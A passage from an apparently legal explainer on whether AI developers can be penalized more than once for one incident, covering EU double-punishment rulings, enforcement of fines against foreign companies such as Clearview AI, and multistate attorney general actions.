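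The Charter also prohibits punishing someone twice for the same offense. This can apply to administrative fines if they are severe enough to count as criminal. Italy's competition authority fined Volkswagen €5 million in 2016 over cars with software that cheated emissions tests. A German prosecutor fined the company €1 billion in 2018, and that fine became final before the Italian one. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the German fine could bar the Italian one if both concerned the same facts.

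The Court allowed an exception in a 2022 case about the Belgian postal company bpost, accepting that two authorities can punish the same conduct under laws with different aims. Clear rules must let companies foresee both punishments, the authorities must coordinate their cases and bring them close together in time, and the combined penalties must match the seriousness of the conduct. Under those conditions, a privacy regulator and the Commission could each fine a provider whose neglect of security caused its model to leak personal data.

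Collecting a fine can be harder than defending it in court. National authorities can enforce a Commission fine against a company's property anywhere in the EU, but American courts generally refuse to enforce foreign governments' penalties. The Dutch privacy regulator fined the American facial recognition company Clearview AI €30.5 million in 2024. Clearview had no European office, and its chief legal officer called the decision unenforceable.

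A foreign company that publishes its model weights for free and sells nothing in Europe can safely ignore a fine under the AI Act, but the biggest American model providers can't, because they have offices and customers there. The Act requires many foreign providers to appoint a representative in the EU, but doesn't expressly make the representative pay the provider's fine.

### Can several governments penalize one incident?

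Several states can each penalize a developer for the same incident. The constitutional ban on double jeopardy applies to criminal punishment, and courts usually accept a legislature's decision to call a penalty civil. Even in criminal cases, two states can prosecute the same act because each enforces its own law. A developer would instead have to argue that the combined penalties are excessive, or that one state is punishing harm that occurred in another.

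The EU can fine a company that American authorities have already punished. Its courts have held that the ban on double punishment doesn't prevent this, and that the Commission need not subtract the American penalty. For the largest developers, the European fine could be hundreds of times larger than the three states' first-violation penalties combined.

Attorneys general often investigate together, as a coalition of states did when it subpoenaed OpenAI in June 2026. They can negotiate one settlement and divide the money, but no state has to join. Google paid 40 states $391.5 million in 2022 over how it tracked users' locations. Texas stayed out, and in 2025 Google agreed to pay that state alone $1.375 billion to settle privacy claims that included location tracking.
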